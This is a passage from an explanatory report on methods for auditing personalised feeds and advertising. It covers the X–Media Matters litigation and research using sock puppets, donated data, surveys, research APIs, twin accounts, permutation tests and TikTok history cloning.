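Judge Reed O'Connor refused to dismiss the case on August 29, 2024. He accepted Texas as a suitable venue because Media Matters had targeted advertisers headquartered there, including AT&T, according to *Texas judge who owns Tesla stock* (Hetzner, 2024). The refusal did not endorse X's account of the test, because a judge at this stage asks whether the plaintiff's allegations would support a claim if they were true. Law&Crime's *'Sufficient allegations'* reported that the trial was then due in April 2025.

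It did not happen on that date. In January 2025 X listed the advertisers it believed the article had affected. Media Matters said that none was based in Texas and asked O'Connor to move the case to California, but he ruled in May that the request came too late. In July the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, overturned that decision in *In re Media Matters for America* (Graves, 2025). O'Connor had considered only the delay, and none of the eight factors that courts must weigh, such as access to evidence and the cost to witnesses. He refused the transfer again in September (Koenig, 2025, *Media Matters Again Denied Transfer Of X's Nazi Posts Suit*).

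On August 21, 2026, the Fifth Circuit withdrew its earlier opinion and issued a new one. It again ordered O'Connor to vacate his refusal and carry out a fuller analysis (Graves, 2026, *In re Media Matters for America*). It also kept a separate appeal by Media Matters on hold until he had done so.

The disputes over evidence bear more directly on whether the test was fair. On April 23, 2026, O'Connor ordered Media Matters to give X lists of its employees and information about its editorial process (Brewer, 2026, *Judge Orders Media Matters To Give X Its Employee Lists*). Editorial records could show whether staff knew that the pairings were rare and chose to leave that out. X has to prove something like this because its business disparagement claim requires malice as well as a false statement.

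On July 23 O'Connor also ordered X to produce formerly public posts that X had deleted. Mealey's' *Motions To Compel Partially Granted In X Corp. Ad Dispute* (2026) notes that the order excludes posts that users deleted themselves. JNS's *Judge orders X to share deleted antisemitic posts with Media Matters* reports that X also had to hand over related internal communications by August 31. Media Matters wanted the material as evidence that X "knew or should have known" what the accounts in Media Matters' article were posting.

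These records could also help classify the harm. If X's rules allowed a pro-Nazi post, its pairing with the IBM advertisement was a harmful combination that harmed the brand. If the post broke the rules, it was a harmful item that X had failed to remove. Neither report of the order gives the number of advertisements X showed to people who followed such accounts, which would settle the argument about rarity.

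X's subsidiaries also sued Media Matters in Ireland and Singapore. A California court temporarily blocked those suits, but in December 2025 the Ninth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the order. It held that Media Matters had waived its objection by litigating in Ireland for more than a year without raising it. The litigation has been expensive for a nonprofit, and Media Matters laid off a dozen employees in May 2024 while it faced what its president, Angelo Carusone, called "a legal assault on multiple fronts". (X had less success against the Center for Countering Digital Hate. A judge dismissed that suit in March 2024 and wrote that X had brought it to punish the group for its criticism, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported.)

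### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, opened an investigation into whether Media Matters had illegally colluded with companies that stopped advertising on X. The FTC demanded internal communications, budget documents and any evidence of coordination with other advocacy groups, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Andrew Ferguson targets news media as FTC chair* (2025). The attorneys general of Texas and Missouri had already made their own demands, and federal courts had blocked both.

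Media Matters sued the FTC in June. On August 15 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the FTC's demand, calling the case "a straightforward First Amendment violation". In October a divided appeals panel declined to suspend her order. The two judges in the majority observed that the FTC had not told Media Matters "what, if any, law" it might have broken.

The FTC withdrew its demand on April 16, 2026, three days after the appeals court heard oral argument. MLex's *US FTC moves to voluntarily dismiss appeal in Media Matters suit* (2026) quotes the FTC as saying it no longer needed the documents because it had settled with three advertising agencies. Media Matters (2026) attributes the withdrawal to fear of another defeat. The two sides ended the case on May 4. The FTC confirmed that Media Matters was not the target of an investigation and agreed never to send it a substantially similar demand.

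The judges in this dispute did not assess the test account, because the FTC was asking what Media Matters and the advertisers had done about the findings. The case still matters to anyone who audits advertising, because advertisers are the most likely to act on a report of bad pairings. If a regulator regards their response as a boycott, it may investigate the auditor even if the test was well designed.

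### What an auditor has to disclose

Better disclosure could, however, answer most of X's complaint about the method. X objects to the steps Media Matters took, but it also objects that readers could not have known about them. An auditor who wants to avoid the charge should publish at least the following:

- The account's age, its settings and a full list of whom it followed, with the reason for each choice. If the account is private during the test, the auditor can release the list afterward.
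- Everything the account did, including how often it refreshed and how many advertisements it saw per hour compared with a typical user.
- The total number of advertising slots the auditor recorded, how many contained a harmful pairing, and any sessions or accounts that found nothing.
- The rule for ending the test. An auditor who stops at the first pairing and divides one by the number of slots seen will, on average, report a rate nearly five times too high when the true rate is 1 in 100.
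- Screenshots or recordings of the whole feed, so that readers can see what surrounded each pair.
- A plain statement, near the headline, of which users the account resembles and whether the auditor knows how many of them exist.

The Journal also left out the number of slots, which is among the easiest items to provide because a script can count slots as it saves them. With that number, readers can calculate a rate for the persona and judge whether heavy refreshing explains the result.

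The auditor should also run a more ordinary account, because disclosing an account's odd setup does not make it representative. In this case, the auditor could have followed the same extremists along with about 200 unrelated accounts, but no large advertisers, and scrolled at a normal pace. The report might then have stated that the account was shown 4 major brands' advertisements beside pro-Nazi posts in 2,000 advertising slots, and that an otherwise identical account following no extremists was shown none. X could still reply that few people use its site that way, but it would have to say how many do.

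## The case for studying real users instead of scripted ones

Some academic researchers agree with X that an audit should follow real users, but for a different reason. They argue that a feed responds to behavior, so a script that does not behave like a person will not see what a person would. They would rather measure harms with donated browsing data, browser extensions that record volunteers' screens, surveys, or the platforms' own records.

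*Auditing TikTok's Recommender System with Sock Puppets* (Aarne, 2022) describes a TikTok account that the Wall Street Journal ran in 2021. The account posed as a 24-year-old from Kentucky and watched videos with tags such as "depression" and "sad" twice, and all other videos once. After 224 videos and 36 minutes, 93 percent of what TikTok recommended was about depression. Aarne points out that few people have only one interest. A real 24-year-old with depression probably also likes football or cooking, which would give TikTok something else to recommend.

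### Two audits of YouTube

*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, by Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (December 2023), used 100,000 sock puppets divided into five political groups, from very left to very right. Each puppet watched 100 random videos matching its group's politics, for 30 seconds each. It then opened one more video and followed YouTube's "up next" suggestions for 20 steps. The puppets did not log in, because Google requires phone verification for an account.

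The suggested videos hardly became more extreme. On a scale from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right), the average for the very-right group moved from 0.77 to 0.79. But the share of suggestions from channels that earlier researchers had listed as problematic, such as those promoting QAnon and other conspiracy theories, rose from 1.2 percent at the first step to 2.5 percent at the tenth. That share is small, but 36.1 percent of the puppets received at least one such suggestion.

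The paper's abstract misleadingly calls these puppets "users". Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that their accounts accepted every suggestion and that real viewers do not. If a viewer took the top suggestion 70 percent of the time (an invented figure), the chance of following ten in a row would be 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent. The audit therefore shows what YouTube would recommend to someone who never chose a video, but gives little idea of how many people see the same recommendations.

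Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, kept the automated accounts but based their behavior on real people. They used the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans on a panel run by Nielsen, an audience-measurement company. For each person they studied, the experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers took a run of 120 YouTube videos that the person had watched.
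2. Four logged-in bots watched the first 60, so that YouTube received the same history from each.
3. One bot, the control, continued with the 60 videos the person had watched next.
4. The other three stopped imitating the person and chose 60 videos by rule. One always took the top suggestion in the sidebar, another picked at random from the sidebar, and the last picked at random from the homepage.

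The researchers then scored how partisan the videos in the second half were and subtracted:

user preference = partisanship of the control bot's videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos

Because the bots had identical histories when they split, any consistent difference afterward comes from how they chose their videos. If a person's own next videos average 0.15 and the rule-following bot's average 0.05, the person's choices account for the extra 0.10. If the bot's videos averaged 0.20 instead, YouTube would be recommending more partisan videos than the person had chosen.

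Hosseinmardi and colleagues ran this comparison for 125 people, most of whom had watched far-right videos. The estimated difference was positive for all three rules: 0.029 for the top suggestion, 0.016 for the random sidebar choice and 0.047 for the homepage. On average, people chose more partisan videos than they would have seen by following YouTube's recommendations. The difference was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers.

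The researchers also tested what happens when someone's tastes change. They had bots watch 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switch to a centrist's. Within about 30 more videos, the sidebar suggestions looked like a centrist's. The homepage adjusted more slowly and still recommended a few far-right videos after the bots had watched 90 videos from the centrist's history. For the woman recovering from an eating disorder in the earlier example, the homepage's slow adjustment might matter more than the average.

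The two audits are compatible. YouTube can make what the average viewer watches more moderate while still recommending a conspiracy channel once in every 40 suggestions, and those recommendations would barely change an average of partisanship.

The subtraction also does not completely isolate user choice. The panelists had been using YouTube for some time before the recording began, and its recommendations may already have shaped their tastes. The method counts any such influence as the user's own preference. The replay was also inexact, because the bots condensed months of viewing into two or three days and, according to the paper's 2023 preprint, watched each video for half as long as the person had.

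### How much an account's settings matter

Auditors often choose an account's settings for convenience. In *Auditing the audits*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024) tested two such settings, the number of accounts a sock puppet follows and the number of posts it reads per session. They built a simulated version of Twitter and trained it on the behavior of volunteers who had installed a browser extension. They then generated two feeds for each of 6,363 real accounts, one chronological and one ranked by how likely the user was to like or retweet each post, and compared the typical age of the posts.

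| Setting | Median age, chronological | Median age, ranked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows 10 to 100 accounts | 2.76 hours | 4.78 hours | 1.7 |
| Follows a realistic number | 47 minutes | 4.52 hours | 5.8 |
| Reads 10 posts per session | 25 minutes | 4.48 hours | 10.8 |
| Reads 50 posts per session | 67 minutes | 4.52 hours | 4.1 |

In the simulation, an auditor whose accounts followed few people would conclude that ranking makes posts less than twice as old, when the factor for realistic accounts is nearly six. Real audits have used accounts that follow few people. One earlier study of Twitter followed 55 to 59 accounts with each puppet, and Media Matters followed 30, whereas three-quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150. The simulation did not reproduce Twitter's algorithm, so the exact ratios may not apply to the real site. Post age is not itself a harm, but an auditor who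 misjudges it by a factor of three could easily misjudge the rate of a harmful pairing too.

Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2024), in *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms*, compared scripted accounts directly with real users. Before the 2022 US midterm elections, they opened 20 Twitter accounts that each started by following one Senate candidate. Half then followed accounts that Twitter suggested, while the other half followed people their existing contacts had retweeted. The researchers also collected the contacts of 928 real followers of the same candidates.

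Scripted accounts that started with a Republican ended up with 19.63 percent right-leaning contacts if they used Twitter's suggestions and 78.91 percent if they used retweets. The real followers had 42.52 percent, which was between the two results but far from both.

An auditor could not count on real users' results falling between those of the two kinds of scripted accounts. Duskin and colleagues also measured the share of contacts' posts that concerned false or misleading claims about the election. For followers of Democratic candidates, the share was 0.076 percent for scripted accounts that used Twitter's suggestions, 0.065 percent for those that used retweets, and 0.11 percent for real people. Some of the differences may also come from the age of the accounts, since the scripted ones were only weeks old.

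### Simulating two people

A more ambitious solution is to train software to imitate particular users. For *PersonaAct*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded two people using short-video apps, collecting 1,719 videos along with how long each person watched and what they liked. An automated interviewer asked them about their habits and wrote a persona for each. The researchers then trained an image-capable language model to predict, from a video's frames and sound, how long each person would watch it.

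They tested the model on later sessions not used in training. For the first person, its predictions were off by an average of 5.1 seconds, and half of that person's views lasted 5 seconds or less. For the second, whose viewing times varied much more, the average error was 19.08 seconds, almost the same as the 19.09 seconds for a generic language model without the training.

The trained model did better than the generic one on relative error, which prevents a few long videos from dominating the result. For the first person, the trained model scored 0.617, roughly like guessing 9.5 seconds for a 5-second view, while the generic model scored 1.161, which is like guessing 19 seconds. Zhao and colleagues did not compare the trained model with a simple rule, such as always guessing the person's median, which might have done nearly as well.

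Their most useful result for auditors is that, for the first person, training on recorded behavior reduced error far more than the written persona description did. Removing the description raised the relative error only from 0.617 to 0.633, while removing the training raised it to 1.161. If this holds for more than one person, a detailed biography adds little realism to a sock puppet, and auditors need records of what such people actually do. The two users liked only 6.5 percent of the videos they saw, for example, so an account that likes everything on its topic is unusual.

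### Who donates, and what they can give

Real users' data would avoid the problem of imitation, but few people hand it over. In Europe, users have a legal right to request their data from a platform, and researchers can ask them to share it. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) describes an attempt to collect TikTok data this way from 1,590 people who had already completed a survey. Only 430 signed up, and 203 of them never came back, so at most 227 people, about one in seven of the original group, shared their data.

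Some files are also nearly empty. In *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a study of the 2024 US elections, 466 people submitted TikTok data for $5 each, but only 119 of the files contained a record of what the person had watched. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) reports 100 valid TikTok donations at $15 each. Some of the videos had disappeared by the time the researchers looked them up.

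Small samples are especially likely to miss harms that affect few people. Suppose again that 1 percent of users are in serious debt. A group of 227 donors, the most that the European study could have had, would include about two of them, with a 10 percent chance of including none. If people in debt are half as likely to donate, the chance of including none rises to about 32 percent.

The people most at risk may well be less willing to donate their data. Someone who is hiding a gambling problem or an eating disorder has good reason to keep their viewing history private. In 2023 the Journal imitated the Instagram feeds of men who followed young gymnasts and also looked for sexual content. Those men would almost certainly refuse to donate. Hosseinmardi and colleagues partly avoided this problem because Nielsen's panel was large and its members had not signed up for a study of extremism. Even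 so, only 17 viewing histories fell into the study's heaviest far-right category.

Donated histories may also lack the information needed to detect a harmful combination. A browsing record shows what someone watched but not the recommendations they ignored, and the donors in the European study did not have to share their advertising data. A browser extension can record more. The one Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used recorded every post that appeared in a volunteer's Twitter feed, along with the volunteer's reaction. But only 739 of the 2,258 people who installed it were active on Twitter, and an extension on a computer misses what people see in phone apps.

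Auditors who rely on real users also can't construct alternative versions of a user's profile or history, as Morosini and colleagues note, so they can't change one thing and compare the results. If a man in debt sees many betting advertisements, his data alone will not show whether the cause was his searches for loans, his age, or his habit of watching football.

### Surveys and company records

Surveys can reach people who would never share their browsing history, and they let researchers ask about harm directly. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 482 Americans aged 13 to 17 for *Measurement of American adolescents’ experiences of online harms*. In the previous four weeks, 9.6 percent had come across online content encouraging self-harm, compared with 5.1 percent who had come across such content offline. Girls were nearly twice as likely as boys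 to say that other people's posts or messages had made them feel worse about themselves (29.1 percent against 15.5 percent).

The survey also asked about individual platforms. In *Risks faced by teens online vary by platform, study shows*, Newcomb (2026) quotes one of the researchers as saying that unwanted contact was most common on Snapchat, while Instagram tended to have more harmful content. A regulator could use such answers to decide which platform to investigate.

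Surveys are much less precise about what people saw. About one in three English students in the survey described earlier had encountered self-harm content in a month, more than three times the American figure. Part of the gap probably comes from how the questions were worded, since content about self-harm does not always encourage it. Few people could say afterward which advertisement had followed which video.

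The most informative study of this kind combined a survey with a platform's own data. Reuters' *Exclusive-Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025) reported in October that Meta's researchers had asked teenagers how Instagram made them feel about their bodies, then examined what Instagram showed them. According to the full story, which Deccan Chronicle carried under a similar headline, 223 of the 1,149 teenagers often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram. Posts that focused on bodies, judged them or touched on disordered eating made up 10.5 percent of what those teenagers saw, compared with 3.3 percent for the rest.

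This study comes close to directly measuring a personalization-only harm. Instagram did not ban the posts, and Meta's screening tools, which look for rule violations, missed 98.5 percent of the sensitive content that the company thought might be unsuitable for teenagers. No outsider could have done the study, because it required both the teenagers' answers and a record of their feeds.

Meta's researchers cautioned that they could not tell whether Instagram had made the teenagers feel worse or unhappy teenagers had looked for such posts. Jenny Radesky, a pediatrician who reviewed the study for Reuters, said it supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and feeds them more harmful content. That is plausible, but the teenagers' own searches might also explain the difference. Two test accounts could help separate these explanations if neither searched for anything and only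 one lingered on such posts.

Even complete records can mislead if the company averages them across all users. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's simulation, dividing users by political leaning showed that ranking by predicted engagement mostly favored politicians whom each group already agreed with. Averaged across all users, the same ranking made posts by far-right French politicians appear 69.6 percent more often, which on its own looks like a bias toward the right.

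### What official research interfaces leave out

Outsiders can get some company data without a leak, because the European Union's Digital Services Act says large platforms must give approved researchers access to public data. Meta and TikTok do this mainly through interfaces that researchers can query for posts. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) tested how complete the data from these interfaces is. The researchers ran two sock-puppet accounts during the 2024 US and 2025 German election campaigns, saved more than 4,000 posts from Instagram's Explore feed and TikTok's For You feed, and then looked for the same posts through the interfaces.

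On Instagram, 49.35 percent of the posts came from accounts with fewer than 25,000 followers, which Meta's interface excluded for much of the study. Meta has since lowered the limit to 1,000 followers, which would have excluded 11.45 percent of the posts, and then to the current 100, which would exclude 2.47 percent. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) repeats the 49.35 percent figure without mentioning these changes, which makes Meta's present limit seem much more restrictive than it is.

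TikTok's data had gaps mainly because posts became unavailable over time. Within weeks, between 17.7 and 23.3 percent of the posts were gone because TikTok had removed them or their owners had deleted or hidden them. Political posts disappeared about twice as often as others, and some of the missing posts had more than a million views. Both companies also require researchers to delete their copies of posts that are no longer available. If TikTok removes a dangerous video after many people have seen it, researchers who rely on its interface may never be able to study it.

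The interfaces also leave out details about the posts they do return. Bekavac and Mayer cite a July 2023 comparison in which TikTok's interface supplied 32 data fields per post, while its website sent 186 to the user's browser. For one Instagram post, they counted 100 fields in Meta's interface and 236 in the browser. Judging by their names, some of the missing fields record whether the platform attached a warning to a post or reduced its reach.

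For harmful combinations, these omissions matter less than the design of the interfaces. The interfaces supply posts but not what appeared next to them in a particular person's feed, which an auditor needs to know. *TikTok's Research API* (2025) found that videos published as ads were consistently missing, so on TikTok the auditor could not even look up the advertisement.

The percentages come from only two accounts, both focused on politics, so they may not hold for other kinds of feed. But sock puppets do not need to behave realistically for this comparison, because TikTok's research interface should be able to return any video that TikTok shows to any account. Bekavac and Palmieri argue that researchers need independently collected data to check official data.

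### Which source can answer which question

| Source | Question it can answer | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted test account | What does the platform show an account that behaves this way? | Whether anyone does behave this way |
| Test account replaying a real history | Would the recommender have chosen differently from the user? | Any earlier influence on the user's tastes |
| Donated history | What did this person watch over several months? | Ignored recommendations and, often, advertisements |
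| Browser extension | What appeared on this volunteer's screen, and in what order? | Phone apps and people who do not volunteer |
| Survey | How many people report a harm, and who are they? | The exact items, and what was next to them |
| Research interface | Who posted this item, and how far did it spread? | Whose feeds it reached, and what surrounded it |
| Company records | What did each user see, and how often? | How users felt, unless the company asks them |

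Measuring the pairing of debt advice and betting advertisements would take several of these methods. A survey could estimate the share of users who are in serious debt, which is also their share of the audience, s(u), if they use the platform about as much as everyone else. If a few dozen of them agreed to donate their histories, test accounts could replay those histories and record which advertisement appeared beside each video, giving an estimate of r(u). Meta could do this with far less effort by asking a sample of users about their debts and looking up the advertisements it had shown them.

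## How to separate the effect of personalization from everything else

A betting advertisement under a debt video does not prove that the platform tailored either one. The bookmaker may have been advertising to everyone that evening because of a big match, or the platform may have been testing a new layout on randomly chosen users. To attribute the advertisement to personalization, an auditor has to show that an account without the interest in debt would have seen fewer such advertisements.

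### Designing the comparison

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether watching debt advice leads a platform to show an account more betting advertisements. A sound experiment has seven steps:

1. State the comparison before collecting any data. Here the attribute is watching debt advice, and the outcome is the share of advertising slots that contain a betting advertisement.
2. Create matched accounts with the same age, location, device and settings, and choose at random which of them will have the attribute.
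3. Add identical twins, which are extra accounts that copy one of the others in every respect. Any difference between twins is random variation.
4. Train the accounts. One group watches 50 debt videos, and the other watches 50 videos on a harmless subject such as gardening.
5. Run all the accounts at the same time and from the same place.
6. Record every slot, including the many that contain nothing harmful.
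7. Compare the groups with a permutation test, which measures how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed.

The comparison accounts watch gardening videos because accounts that watched nothing would differ from the debt accounts in how much they had watched as well as in the subject. *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings* (Datta, Tschantz and Datta, 2014) used an idle comparison group despite this problem. One group of automated browsers visited websites about substance abuse while another waited, and both then collected Google's advertisements from a news site. Only the browsers that had visited the substance abuse sites received advertisements for Watershed Rehab, although Google's page of inferred interests showed no difference between the groups. Visiting those sites clearly changed the advertisements, but the pages also covered other subjects,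 so the researchers did not claim that Google had responded to an interest in substance abuse as such.

### How much identical accounts differ

The idea of using twins comes from research on search engines. Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Personalization of Web Search*, listed several reasons why two people might get different results for the same search even if the search engine knew nothing about them. It constantly updates its index, its data centers may hold slightly different copies, it favors local results, and it tests changes on some users. The researchers removed what they could, by sending each search from all accounts at the same moment, to the same Google address and from similar internet (IP) addresses. They could not remove Google's tests, so they ran one account in each experiment twice. To study gender, for example, they used a male account, a female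 account, an account marked "other" and a second female account. They could then calculate

effect of personalization = (difference between test account and control) − (difference between control and its twin)

"Measuring Personalization of Web Search" compared the Google results of 200 real users with those of control accounts. On average, a user's results were 11.7 percentage points more likely to differ from a control's than two controls' results were to differ from each other. The study also varied attributes on test accounts, using pairs of identical accounts to measure random differences. Only logging in and the IP address made more difference than appeared between identical accounts, while age, gender and search history did not. The experiments date from 2012 and 2013, so they are weak evidence about Google today, but they show why an audit needs duplicate accounts. Without the second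 female account, any random difference between the male and female accounts could have been mistaken for an effect of gender.

A search can also influence the next one. When the researchers searched for "test" and then "touring", Google included results about Turing tests. The influence disappeared after ten minutes, so they waited 11 minutes between searches. Someone auditing a feed can't remove the influence of earlier viewing this way, because its effect on later recommendations is part of what they are trying to measure.

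The feeds of twin accounts can therefore diverge. If one twin happens to get a betting video in the first minute and watches it, the platform may recommend more, and a week later the two feeds may look quite different. An auditor with only one pair could badly misjudge this random variation, so several pairs are needed. *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation* (2021) describes an audit of Amazon that had two pairs of twins among its 40 accounts. The audit counted a difference in search results as personalization only if it was larger than the difference between twins.

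Datta and colleagues ran all their browsers on one machine, which kept the location identical but might have let Google notice that the browsers belonged together. *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022) gave every account its own IP address, partly to disguise the automation. If the auditor assigns the attribute at random, the differences between addresses will not systematically favor either group.

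### Testing whether a difference is real

A permutation test is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose eight accounts each record 200 advertising slots. The four that watched debt videos see 9, 8, 7 and 6 betting advertisements, and the four that watched gardening videos see 4, 3, 2 and 1. The averages are 7.5 and 2.5, a difference of 5. If debt videos had no effect, each account would have seen the same number of betting advertisements whichever group it was in, so the group labels would be arbitrary.

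There are 70 ways to divide eight accounts into two groups of four. The auditor calculates the difference for every division and counts how many produce a difference of 5 or more. Only the actual division does, so

p = 1 ÷ 70 ≈ 0.014

Chance would produce a result this strong about 1.4 percent of the time. The number of accounts limits how small p can get. With three accounts in each group, there are only 20 ways to divide them, so p cannot fall below 0.05, however many slots the accounts record.

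The more familiar chi-squared test would treat the 1,600 slots as independent observations. They are not, because the slots in one account all reflect the same profile, and all the accounts draw on the same advertisers' budgets. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) compared the tests on two groups of browsers that behaved identically, so any significant difference was a false alarm. The chi-squared test gave 12 false alarms, while each of the permutation tests gave one.

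An auditor who can run only a few browsers at once can still build up a large sample by running them in successive blocks. Datta and colleagues could run only ten at a time, and the advertisements changed over time. They therefore assigned the treatment at random within each block and exchanged labels only between browsers in the same block, so they never compared browsers run on different days. A significant result showed that the browsers' behavior had changed the advertisements, but it could not show whether Google or an advertiser was responsible, or whether ordinary users would see the same thing.

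### Harms that depend on two traits

Some harms mainly affect people who have two traits at once. In the invented example below, each figure is the share of slots in which a betting advertisement appears beside a debt video.

| | Ignores football | Follows football |
|---|---|---|
| Does not watch debt advice | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Watches debt advice | 0.5% | 2.0% |

Football alone adds 0.3 percentage points to the lowest rate, and debt advice alone adds 0.4. If the two effects simply added up, an account with both traits would have a rate of 0.8 percent. The actual rate is 2.0 percent, so the excess is

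2.0 − 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.2 percentage points

The 0.1 goes back in because both of the subtracted rates include it.

An auditor who changes one trait at a time would miss this. They would start with a default account, add football to one copy and debt advice to another, and find two small effects. They would never create the account with both traits, which encounters the pairing 20 times as often as the default. Starting from that account would reveal the high rate. Removing football would lower it by 1.5 points, and removing debt advice would lower it by 1.6. But without an account that has neither trait, the auditor could not calculate how much of the harm depends on having both.

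The excess does not prove that the platform considered the two traits together. Suppose debt advice fills 10 percent of the video slots of people who watch it and 2 percent of everyone else's. Suppose betting fills 20 percent of the advertising slots of football fans and 5 percent of everyone else's. If the two systems choose independently, the pairing rates are

- 2% × 5% = 0.1% for people with neither trait
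- 2% × 20% = 0.4% for people who only follow football
- 10% × 5% = 0.5% for people who only watch debt advice
- 10% × 20% = 2.0% for people with both

These are exactly the rates in the table. Each system responded to a single trait, and the excess arose because the two rates multiply. The excess still harms people with both traits, but the remedy would be to check pairs, since neither system has done anything unusual. To show that the platform had combined the traits, an auditor would need to find a rate clearly above 2.0 percent.

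To put a margin of error on the excess, the auditor can repeatedly draw a random sample of accounts, with replacement, from each group and recalculate the excess each time. Shuffling accounts among all four groups would test only whether either trait has any effect.

Every extra trait doubles the number of groups, so ten traits would require 1,024. Lécuyer, Ducoffe and colleagues (2014), in *XRay*, found that far fewer accounts could be enough if the effects are strong. Their tool gives each account a different selection of inputs, such as emails, and looks for advertisements that appear in many accounts containing a particular email or small combination of emails, but rarely in the rest. Under their assumptions, the number of accounts needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs. In tests on Gmail, Amazon and YouTube, the tool found 80 to 90 percent of the true links, and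 a similar share of the links it reported were correct. But it can miss inputs that have small effects, which might well include a trait that raises a rate from 0.5 to 2.0 percent of slots.

### Language models as users of X

The audit of X by Morosini and colleagues applied the matched design on a large scale. They wrote 14 personas using US census data and the Pew Research Center's classification of political types, and planned 80 accounts for each. Twenty of the 80 gave X the persona's original details. The other 60, in three groups of 20, gave X a different age, gender or location. GPT-4o, which made the accounts' decisions, always received the original persona. It might therefore react to posts as a 40-year-old man while the account's registered birth date implied an age of 70.

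This separates what the user does from what the platform knows about the user. X rejected many accounts at verification, so only 826 of the planned 1,120 ran. Those 826 accounts recorded over 200,000 exposures to posts in 24 days.

Averaged across all personas, the changes in age, gender and location had almost no effect. Of the 18 effects the researchers estimated, covering three attributes and six kinds of content, two were statistically significant, and neither remained so after a correction for the number of tests. Within individual personas, however, 26 of 252 estimates were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce. Further tests that considered all the personas together gave evidence of effects on every kind of content. Apparently the same change could increase left-leaning posts for one persona and reduce them for another, so the average hid both effects. With at most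 20 accounts in each group, the researchers could not reliably identify which personas X had treated differently.

That pattern resembles a two-trait effect, because X's response to an attribute depended on the persona's behavior. But the audit changed only one visible attribute per account, so it can't show whether X would treat an account differently for being both older and female.

The design also includes a check, apparently by accident. One persona's location changed from one California city to another, but the researchers assigned IP addresses by state, so X probably could not tell the two groups apart. The groups could therefore serve as twins, and any effect of "location" for that persona would be a reason to doubt the results for the other personas.

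The audit's largest differences came from a separate comparison of each account's "For You" and "Following" feeds on X. "Following" lists posts from followed accounts chronologically. Toxic posts were 39.2 percent more common in "For You", polarizing posts 32.3 percent and right-leaning posts 23.3 percent, while left-leaning posts showed no significant change. Because the same account used both feeds, differences between users cannot explain these results. But "For You" also includes posts from accounts the user does not follow, so the comparison measures the whole effect of switching feeds, not the effect of personalization alone.

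Toxic posts increased by 80.3 percent for left-leaning personas and did not change significantly for right-leaning ones. This difference does not show that X directs toxic posts at the left, because the personas were not matched. They followed different accounts and reacted to different posts, and the percentage also depends on how toxic each group's "Following" feed already was.

Even the matched accounts did not keep identical histories. They shared a set of instructions, but as soon as X showed them different posts, they had different things to react to. The measured effect of age therefore includes X's first response to the birth date and everything that followed from it. (The model also opened the replies to 57 percent of posts, which is probably far more than most people do, but the matched comparison only requires that both groups have the same habit.)

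### Copying an account's history

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, found a way to give several TikTok accounts the same viewing history. They ran the mobile app on simulated Android phones and recorded the messages it sent to TikTok about which videos an account had watched. They then rewrote those messages to appear to come from a new account, added the security codes that TikTok checks, and sent them. TikTok personalized the new account's feed as if that account had watched the videos.

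To check this "cloning", they made four clones of an account that had watched cooking videos and requested the next 200 recommendations for each, using a method that did not tell TikTok whether anyone had watched them. The clones and the original did not differ significantly in how many cooking videos they received, and all five received many more than three blank accounts did.

The main experiment tested whether users can get rid of a subject they no longer want to see. In each run, an account searched for cooking, fitness or sports betting, watched 25 of the results, and then scrolled through 200 videos in its feed, watching only those on its subject. In the example the paper plots, betting made up 44.5 percent of this feed, compared with 1.5 percent for an account that skipped everything. The researchers then cloned the account. Some clones skipped every video on the subject, while others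 watched each one and marked it "Not Interested".

In a preliminary test, cooking videos made up 30.5 percent of the feed for clones that kept watching them, 16 percent for those that skipped them and 4.75 percent for those that used the button. The clones had the same histories, so earlier viewing cannot explain the gap. Those that used the button had also watched the videos first, which TikTok normally treats as a sign of interest, so the button alone may have an even larger effect.

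After another 200 videos, some clones started watching the subject again. The researchers called it a relapse if a clone that did so then received significantly more videos on the subject than one that kept rejecting it.

| Subject | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

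These results give a man trying to stop gambling some reason to use the button, but they are weaker than they look. Each relapse test compared two accounts and treated their 200 videos as independent. If an auditor instead treats the five runs as blocks and swaps the labels within each pair, there are 2⁵ = 32 possible arrangements. The cooking result after skipping, where the difference went the same way in all five runs, would have p = 1/32, or about 0.03. The betting results might not be significant.

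Cloning copies only what an account watched in its feed, so the clones did not inherit the original's searches or the 25 videos it had watched from the search results. The experiment did not examine advertisements, but cloning would suit the two-trait problem well. An auditor could copy the history of an account that watches debt advice, have one clone start watching football, and compare the advertisements beside the debt videos.

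### How TikTok feeds drift by topic

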